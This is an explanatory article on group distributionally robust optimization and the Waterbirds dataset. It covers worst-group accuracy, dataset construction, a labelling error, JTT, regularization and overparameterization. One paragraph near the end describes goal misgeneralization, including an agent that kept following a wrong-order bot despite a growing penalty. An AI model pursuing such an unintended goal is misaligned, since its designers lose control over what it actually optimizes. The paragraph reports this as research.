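# Group DRO and Waterbirds: spurious correlations and worst-group robustness

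## Spurious correlations and how Waterbirds was made

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs for testing whether an image classifier relies on the bird or the background. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a training method that aims to keep a classifier from relying on the background. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error over all examples, while group DRO lowers its error on the group of examples where it does worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds and used it, alongside two other tasks, to find out when group DRO works on large neural networks.

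The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). For each training example, an input $x$ with its correct label $y$, a loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. ERM looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

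Every example has the same weight in this average. If one kind of example makes up 1% of the training set, a model can do badly on it and still reach a low average loss, provided it does well on the rest.

A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute of the input and the label that holds for most training examples but not for the task in general. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and most waterbirds appear in front of water while most landbirds appear in front of land. The background is therefore the spurious attribute, and the bird is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label.

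The pixels alone don't determine whether the bird or the background is the spurious feature. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour and digit go together in training but not at test time. Colour is spurious if the task is to name the digit, but the digit's shape is spurious if the task is to name the colour, even though the images are the same. Similarly, if Waterbirds were relabelled by scenery, the bird would become the spurious feature. Deciding which feature is spurious therefore requires knowledge from outside the data, which Sagawa and colleagues supply by dividing the examples into groups.

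A group is all the examples that share both a label and a spurious attribute value. Two types of bird and two types of background make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups, because they are rare in training and the spurious correlation fails in them. Worst-group accuracy, $\min_g \text{Acc}_g$, is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Most researchers who work on Waterbirds try to raise this number.

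Much of the same literature uses the word "shortcut" instead. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, defines shortcuts as features that predict the label in training but not under deployment shift, when the data has a different mix of attributes. The two terms overlap heavily, but a spurious correlation is a property of the data, while shortcut learning is what has happened when a trained model depends on it. The first doesn't strictly imply the second, since a network could ignore the background and classify the image by the bird. Networks tend not to, and one common explanation, which Roder and Schweighofer (2026) adopt in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, is simplicity bias. Simple features tend to dominate a network's predictions, and backgrounds are both simple and large.

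### Building the dataset

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph is labeled with its species and has a pixel-level mask of the bird. Sagawa and colleagues first grouped the species into two classes. Waterbirds are seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin, tern) and what they call waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot, Pacific loon). All other species are landbirds.

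Sagawa and colleagues then used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background from Places, a large database of scene photographs. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 5% on land, and did the reverse for the landbirds. Because they chose these proportions, they know exactly how strong the correlation is. They cut out and pasted every bird, including those placed on a matching background, so traces of the editing shouldn't reveal which group an image belongs to. They also released scripts that anyone can use to rebuild the dataset with other backgrounds or group sizes.

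The training set has 4,795 images:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Roder and Schweighofer list these four counts, which match the two figures in the original paper, a total of 4,795 and a smallest group of 56 waterbirds on land. The counts also match the 95% split in each class. A table with the two class names swapped would fail this check, because its smallest group would be landbirds on land. In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, a long run of albatrosses over water includes an occasional one in a forest, which is an example of the minority group.

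### How a classifier can score well without recognizing birds

A classifier could ignore the bird and predict "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. The other 240 images make up the two minority groups, so its accuracy on both groups, and therefore its worst-group accuracy, would be 0%.

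This problem is separate from class imbalance, which Waterbirds also has, with more than three landbirds for every waterbird. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would exploit only the imbalance. It would be right 76.8% of the time and fail on waterbirds against any background. The background-only classifier fails on both types of bird, but only where the background is unusual for that type. The two problems also need different remedies. If training had as many waterbirds as landbirds, the background would still give the right answer 95% of the time.

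Alavi separates the effects of class imbalance and a shortcut in a simplified linear model. Class imbalance adds a constant to the classifier's score that counts against the rarer class for every input. A shortcut moves the score towards the right answer when it agrees with the label and away from it when it doesn't. In Waterbirds, both effects work against waterbirds on land, so one would expect them to be the worst group. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 62 to 1 among training images with a land background, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by less than 6 to 1 among those with a water background. A forest is therefore much stronger evidence against a waterbird than a lake is against a landbird.

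Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to further train a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs. After 300 passes through the Waterbirds training set, it classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The slides for their talk list the test error for each group: 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land.

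So the network is not the background-only classifier, since it gets most of the minority images right. It has learned something about birds and something about backgrounds, and when the two conflict the background wins too often. What it learned about birds also seems to depend a good deal on those 240 exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer trained ERM models with and without the minority groups, and worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% when they left them out. (Their figure for the full training set is higher than 60.0% at least partly because they didn't train in the same way. They used accuracy on a validation set to decide when to stop, where Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence.)

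### The test set and the weighted average

The validation and test sets in Waterbirds have a different mix of backgrounds from the training set, which matters when comparing scores across papers. Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs and set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, but in the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

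The validation set splits each bird type evenly between land and water backgrounds because the training proportions would leave only about 14 waterbirds on land. Each of those birds would change the group's accuracy by seven percentage points. The even split provides more than a hundred. The Group DRO paper acknowledges that a validation set would normally be a random sample of the training data, and that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with such a skewed set. The balanced set also helps researchers who never look at the group labels. A classifier that uses only the background scores 50% on it instead of 95%, so choosing the model with the best overall validation accuracy already selects against reliance on the background.

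The second choice follows from the first, because the test set no longer has the training proportions and a plain average over it would describe a different population. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the accuracy of each group separately and average the four with weights equal to each group's share of the training set. With these weights, the group errors from their slides give an average error of 2.7%, which is the 97.3% accuracy above. A plain average over a test set with evenly split backgrounds would give an accuracy nearer 87%, assuming that the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds stays about the same.

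Roder and Schweighofer depart from the convention and report unweighted accuracy, because they consider the weighting unsuited to experiments in which the training and test sets contain different groups. Their 93.6% average for ERM and the original 97.3% are therefore different quantities, and the gap between them is little evidence of which model is better. Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem because it involves no weights.

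### A labelling error

Some of the labels are wrong. The Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee are landbirds, but the dataset labels them as waterbirds. This probably happened because a text search for "tern", which is on the list of seabirds, also matched "Western" and "Eastern".

The best evidence for this explanation is the pattern of mistakes in a later dataset. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test set modelled on Waterbirds to check whether corrections to a vision-language model hold up when the background changes. Their table of species labels lists the same three birds as water birds but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. It is hard to think of a habitat criterion that would separate the two towhees, but a search for "tern" does. The paper dates from October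 2026, so at least some later work was still repeating the error about seven years after the original.

The 4,795 training images cover 200 species, an average of about 24 each, so the three mislabeled species account for about 72 images, or around 6% of those labeled as waterbirds. If the test set is similar, a classifier that sorted every bird by its true habitat would lose about six points on each of the two waterbird groups. In practice the loss is probably smaller, because the training labels contain the same mistake and a network can learn to classify the three species as waterbirds. An error of this size can't account for ERM's 40% failure rate on waterbirds on land, but it is a reason to be cautious about differences of a point or two between methods that score around 90%.

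### The other two tasks

Sagawa and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on two datasets that already contained a spurious correlation. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious attribute is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The contradictions written by crowdworkers contain unusually many negation words ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing"), so the presence of such a word is the spurious attribute. The three labels, with and without a negation word, give six groups. The smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples and consists of pairs whose second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word.

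ERM fails on CelebA and MultiNLI in the same way as on Waterbirds. On CelebA, its average test accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. On MultiNLI, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

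## Group DRO: training for the group with the highest loss

Where ERM minimizes an average, in which the minority groups count for little, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes a worst case. It starts from a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that a model might face after training, and looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable of them:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

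The sup is in effect a maximum. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to ERM, so the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ determines what DRO protects against.

### From arbitrary shifts to shifts between groups

One seemingly cautious choice is to include every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. Each of these distributions reweights the individual examples, and the worst one puts extra weight on those with the highest loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this gives a classifier very little protection. A classifier with a lower ordinary error rate than another also has a lower worst-case error rate, as long as that worst case is below 100%. This is because every mistake counts equally and any of them can receive the extra weight, so only the total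 number of mistakes matters.

In Waterbirds, for example, the background-only classifier is wrong on only 5% of the training images, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A classifier that was wrong on 6% of the images in every group would have a worst-group accuracy of 94%, yet it would rank below the background-only classifier under the broad worst case.

Language models have a similar problem. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) point out that the worst-case selection of sentences consists of the hardest and strangest ones, some of them ungrammatical. A model trained to do well on this selection assigns too much probability to bad text.

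Both teams responded by allowing only meaningful shifts. In Hu and colleagues' version, the user sorts the training examples into groups, and only the proportions of the groups can change. They tested this with linear classifiers on handwritten digits, which they divided into two classes, letting the mix of digits shift. The worst-case error was 22.6% for ERM, 23.2% for the broad set and 19.9% for the group version. The group version had a higher ordinary error than ERM, at 17.3% compared with 13.3%.

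Oren and colleagues used an algorithm to sort sentences into topics. A model trained on 10% restaurant reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43 on reviews, compared with 32 for a model trained on reviews alone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Training for the worst mixture of topics lowered the first model's perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points. Oren and colleagues also subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of how unpredictable the topic is for any model. Without this correction, training concentrated on long news stories, which are hard for even a good model to predict.

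Sagawa and colleagues took over the idea of groups but put no limit on how far the proportions can move. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, their set contains every mixture of the $m$ groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \geq 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \right\}$$

The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the least favourable mixture puts all its weight on one group, and the worst case over infinitely many distributions becomes a maximum over $m$ numbers:

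$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

Group DRO minimizes this maximum, estimating each group's expected loss by the average loss over its training examples. Averaging removes the effect of group size, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training requires knowing each example's group, but the model doesn't take the group as an input, so it isn't needed at test time. Unlike Oren's version, group DRO compares raw losses, so a group that is hard for any model, for instance because many of its labels are wrong, can keep the highest loss throughout training.

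The objective was therefore not new. Sagawa and colleagues chose the groups to counter a known spurious correlation, studied the objective in overparameterized networks, and introduced a new training algorithm. Overparameterized networks can reach zero loss on every training example, and so in every group, which leaves no group with a higher loss for the objective to prioritize. The next section discusses this problem.

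### The algorithm

Finding the maximum exactly would require a pass through the whole training set before every update. The algorithm instead keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusts it along with the model. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the $m$ groups at random, with equal chances, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \, \ell(\theta; (x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
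3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model with a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x,y))$.

In practice each step uses a small batch of examples. A simplified step that updates all four groups at once, with equal starting weights of 0.25 and $\eta_q = 1$, shows how the weights move. The losses here are invented:

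| Group | Loss | exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.48 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.13 |

If the losses stayed the same, a second step would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.70. In real training the losses change, because the larger weight makes the model improve faster on that group. Once two groups have equal losses, the ratio between their weights stops changing.

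Step sizes in practice are much smaller. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses 0.01, which in this example would move the largest weight only from 0.250 to 0.252. Since the multiplications accumulate, a group's weight depends on all its losses so far, and one unlucky batch can't change it much. At each step, the earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues gave as much weight as it could to the topics with the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

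Even with gradual weights, problems can occur early in training. Yadav and colleagues keep the group weights equal for the first two of their six passes through the data. Without this warm-up, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 4.8 points from 92.5%. They attribute the drop to overfitting on noisy minority examples before the last layer had settled.

There is a convergence guarantee for convex losses, those with no local minimum other than the global one. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group loss after $T$ steps, with the parameters averaged over those steps, and the lowest worst-group loss that any parameters could reach. Sagawa and colleagues proved that

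$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \leq 2m \sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\right)}{T}}$$

where the constants $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The error falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many. The number of groups matters even more. Going from 4 groups to 64 makes the bound at least 16 times as large, and it takes at least 256 times as many steps to make up for that. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so the theorem covers none of the networks in the paper, and the case for using the algorithm on them is experimental.

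### When the groups are inexact or unknown

Group DRO assumes that someone has identified the spurious attribute and labelled it for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues tested a weaker version of this assumption on CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour. They withheld the spurious attribute, gender, and instead supplied a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four distractors (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). The five yes-or-no attributes and two hair-colour labels form 64 groups.

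With the inexact groups, worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% with ERM, all under the same strong penalty on large weights. The inexact groups kept about 84% of the improvement over ERM. Splitting groups more finely does no harm to the objective in principle, because a low loss on every part of an original group means a low loss on the whole group. Using lipstick in place of gender probably does more harm. Blond women without lipstick share groups with blond men, so the model can lower the loss of those groups by improving on the women alone. Still, lipstick is a good proxy for gender among celebrities. The experiment shows that group DRO can work with an imperfect proxy for the right attribute, but it gives little evidence about cases where nobody has thought of the attribute.

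*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, JTT, that doesn't need group labels on the training examples. JTT first trains a network by ERM for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples that the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each of these examples repeated many times. The idea is that a network that hasn't yet memorized the training set will rely on the background, so its mistakes should be mostly minority examples.

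On Waterbirds, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, JTT reached 81.1%, ERM 47.2% and group DRO 88.9%. Over four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, although it still needs group labels in the validation data to choose its settings.

The guess about minority examples is only partly right. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these were just 19.1% of its mistakes, which therefore totaled about 257 images. Based on the rates that Liu and colleagues report for the other groups, roughly 69 of the mistakes were landbirds on water and 136 were waterbirds on water. Waterbirds on water are a majority group, so more than half of the mistakes were not minority examples.

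A theorem in Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, gives a rosier estimate. Suppose that the background matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the examples, and that the first network's prediction departs from the background in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the same in every group. The minority share of its mistakes is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

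With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this comes to 72%, but the share in JTT's experiment was about 45%. The formula leaves out class imbalance, which Liu and colleagues suspect caused the many mistakes on waterbirds over water.

Those extra images are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the list of mistakes, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every image on the list with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%. So JTT seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and it hardly matters which images it repeats within each group.

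Keeping the list fixed matters, since updating it every ten passes reduced the accuracy to 77.1%. A DRO method that ignores groups and continually trains on the fraction of examples with the highest loss reached 75.9%, barely above ERM. On Waterbirds, at least, training for this broad worst case helps about as little as the theory of Hu and colleagues suggests.

### When a group is missing from training

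JTT and group DRO both depend on training examples in which the spurious correlation fails. Roder and Schweighofer removed these examples from Waterbirds and tested eight training methods, including ERM, along with three general-purpose models that had not been trained on the dataset. In the table, "full" means the complete training set and "reduced" means the majority groups only. All figures are percentages.

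| Method | Worst group, full | Average, full | Worst group, reduced | Average, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3 | 87.4 | 15.9 | 61.5 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| AFR | 78.6 | 88.5 | 22.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| CORAL | 78.4 | 93.6 | 22.0 | 65.0 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
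| AutoBackSwap | above 92.7 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |
| SAM3 (no training) | 38.0 | 64.1 | 38.0 | 64.1 |
| CLIP (no training) | 31.5 | 60.0 | 31.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL (no training) | 70.6 | 86.5 | 70.6 | 86.5 |

Heavy augmentation blends training images and alters their colours. DFR retrains the last layer of an ERM network on data with equal group sizes, while AFR retrains that layer with more weight on the examples the network got wrong. CORAL makes the network's internal features statistically similar across backgrounds. All four methods perform much worse without the minority groups, and DFR goes from the best of them to the worst.

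Group DRO drops from 82.2% to 27.6% because its objective no longer penalizes relying on the background. Only two groups remain, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so mixing them changes only the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds, and the background predicts the label perfectly in every mixture. A classifier that used only the background would make no errors in either group, and its highest group loss would be as low as that of a classifier that recognizes birds. Group DRO's result is slightly below ERM's 33.4%, but both varied by about four points between runs, so the difference means little.

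In principle, no other objective that uses only these images and labels could do better, because classifying by bird and classifying by background fit the reduced data equally well, and the network tends to use the background. The two methods that held up use additional information. Chang and colleagues use the exact outline of the bird in every training image to generate new images. Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, learns to find the bird from rough outlines that one person drew on 287 images in a little over four hours. It then pastes birds onto other backgrounds, which recreates the missing groups. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, was instructed to ignore the background, and its accuracy dropped significantly without that instruction.

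AI safety researchers study the same ambiguity as goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) write in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen when two functions both do well in training but differ at test time, and that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed in this way. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that did so. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, despite a growing penalty that it could observe. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy that resembles DRO. Instead of maximizing average performance on a fixed set of situations, training minimizes the largest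 expected shortfall from the best possible performance. The method's guarantee holds only for idealized training, and in practice it has to find or construct the rare situations in which the two goals require different behaviour. Reduced Waterbirds has no such situations, and group DRO cannot create them.

### Uses in language models

Developers of language models have since used group DRO to decide what mix of data to train on. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) treated the sources of a training corpus, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages, as the groups. They trained a model of 280 million parameters with group DRO and kept only the group weights. They averaged these weights over training and used the averages as the proportions of each source in the training data for a model of 8 billion parameters.

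Compared with the default proportions of The Pile, a public corpus, this raised the large model's average accuracy on a range of tasks by 6.5 percentage points. The large model also reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. Perplexity improved on every source, including those whose share had shrunk, so protecting the worst group didn't harm the others in this case. The approach assumes that the best proportions for a small model are also good for a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) identifies this assumption in all methods that tune the mixture on a small model.

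*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by their current difficulty for the model. It sorts them into bands by how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem is correct. The bands need no outside labels, and a problem changes band as the model improves. One version of the method gives more training weight to bands with a high average loss. The other leaves these weights unchanged and shifts attempts from easy problems to those with more uncertain outcomes, while keeping the average number of attempts per problem fixed.

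They compared both versions with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that reinforces the attempts at each problem that score better than the model's other attempts. They measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts. For Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, weighting the bands improved this share by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0%, and moving the attempts improved it by 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement on a score of 50% would bring it to 55%. The gains are in overall accuracy, so they are stronger evidence that the weights direct training effort well than that the hardest problems benefit most.

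## Why group DRO needs strong regularization

Group DRO has nothing left to correct once a network fits every training example, and how low the average loss must be for that depends on the size of the smallest group. Suppose that the average training loss is $\varepsilon$ and that group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the training set. No example has a negative loss, so the group can't account for more than the whole average, and its own average loss $\hat{L}_g$ has an upper limit:

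$$\hat{L}_g \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{p_g}$$

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so their average loss is at most about 86 times the overall average. The network can still fail badly on them when the overall average is 0.1, but not when it has fallen to 0.00001. A network that fits every training image has therefore minimized both the ERM and group DRO objectives, whichever one it was trained on.

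Its test loss can still differ greatly between groups. If $\delta_g$ is the generalization gap of group $g$, here its test loss minus its training loss, then the worst-group test loss is

$$\max_g \left(\hat{L}_g + \delta_g\right)$$

When every group's training loss is near zero, the test losses consist almost entirely of the gaps between training and test loss, which neither objective includes. Sagawa and colleagues argue that the gap is small for common groups and large for rare ones, which is why the average test accuracy still looks good. They therefore regularize the network until it can no longer fit the training set perfectly. This should shrink the gaps, so that a low training loss in a group carries over to new images. It also forces the network to make some training errors, and the objective then determines how those errors are distributed across groups.

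### Results by type of regularization

To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. They ran standard training to convergence with the usual settings, which include mild regularization. ERM still classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples correctly on all three datasets. For the strong penalty, they raised the coefficient $\lambda$ of the $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ term in the loss from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they kept the standard settings but trained for only a small, fixed number of passes over the data. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

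| Training | Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
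| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Part of group DRO's lead in the lower rows comes from ERM getting worse. A fairer comparison is between group DRO with early stopping and the best ERM result for each dataset. On that comparison, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher by 26.0 points on Waterbirds, 47.2 on CelebA and 11.7 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 4.1, 3.0 and 1.1 points lower than standard ERM's. With the strong penalty, it was only 0.7 points lower on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA.

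Regularization on its own clearly doesn't protect the rare groups. Under the strong penalty, ERM got only 35.7% of the worst group right even in training on Waterbirds, which is 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The other 36 images lower the average training accuracy by less than one point, so an objective that looks only at the average has little reason to fix them. Group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst training group under the same penalty. (The early-stopping figures are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 74.2% in training and 86.0% in testing, an apparently negative gap. One possible reason is that the training figure is an average over a pass during which the network was still improving.)

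The first row fits the zero-loss argument less well. Both Waterbirds networks classified every training image correctly, yet group DRO scored 17 points higher on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error for a similar ERM network at about two points, so chance in the test set can't explain the difference. The argument shows that networks with near-zero training loss score about the same on either objective, but training on the two objectives can still lead to quite different networks. That evidently happened on Waterbirds, though the two results were nearly identical on CelebA and MultiNLI.

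On MultiNLI, BERT's worst-group accuracy with a stronger weight penalty was similar to or worse than with its default of no penalty, and only early stopping helped. The experiments are therefore better evidence for keeping a network from fitting its training data perfectly than for any particular way of doing so.

### Adjusting for group size

Even a strong penalty leaves the gaps uneven. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a rough estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

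$$\min_\theta \max_g \left(\hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant chosen by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The square root comes from standard theoretical bounds, in which the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

With $C = 2$, the added term is about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the two groups count equally when the loss on landbirds on land is 0.23 higher. These terms don't depend on the parameters, so they would have no effect in ERM, but in group DRO they affect which group has the highest adjusted loss. They don't replace regularization, because a network with zero loss in every group also minimizes the adjusted objective.

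On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$ it overcompensated, so the small groups improved but the large ones got worse. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

### Why larger models can do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied the size of the model to look for an explanation of the large gap on rare groups. They used upweighting, which gives every group the same total weight in the loss, because it is easier to analyse than group DRO.

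Small ResNets trained on CelebA ranged in width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Networks wide enough to fit the training set perfectly misclassified over 60% of that group in testing. On Waterbirds, logistic regressions used between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, while models with zero training error did no better than 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew on both datasets. Under ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, so using a small model is not enough by itself.

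The small models show that some patterns work reasonably well for all groups. A large model could use those patterns too, and memorize the training examples that don't fit them. To find out why it doesn't, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues built a linear model with three kinds of input. The core feature is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus random noise. The spurious feature is the spurious attribute (also $+1$ or $-1$) plus much less noise. The remaining $N$ features are pure noise.

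The noise features make memorization possible. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights changes the model's score for that example and hardly affects any other. But this makes the weights larger, and gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the smallest weights that fit every example with a fixed margin. It is therefore biased towards solutions that memorize as little as possible.

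A classifier that uses the spurious feature only has to memorize the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. One that uses the core feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all $n$ examples, because the noise in that feature puts some examples from every group on the wrong side or too close to the boundary. The proof makes this precise with bounds on the size of the weights:

$$\lVert w_{\text{spu}}\rVert^2 \leq \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \geq \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

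The $\gamma$s are constants and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is the typical squared length of a noise vector. The first bound holds for at least one classifier that ignores the core feature, and the second for every classifier that ignores the spurious feature. When minority examples are rare enough, a classifier that uses the spurious feature can have smaller weights than any that uses the core feature instead. In Waterbirds, a classifier that used the background would have to memorize 240 exceptions. Ignoring the constants, a classifier that used the bird would need smaller weights only if it had to memorize fewer than 240 of the 4,795 images.

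They prove that, with enough noise features, the worst-group error of the limiting classifier is at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features, an upweighted model can have a worst-group error below 1/4 on very large samples from the same kind of data. The theorem applies only if at most one training example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds, and there are at least 100 such examples, which implies a training set of over 200,000. It therefore shows that this mechanism can give a large model a very high worst-group error, but it doesn't apply to Waterbirds.

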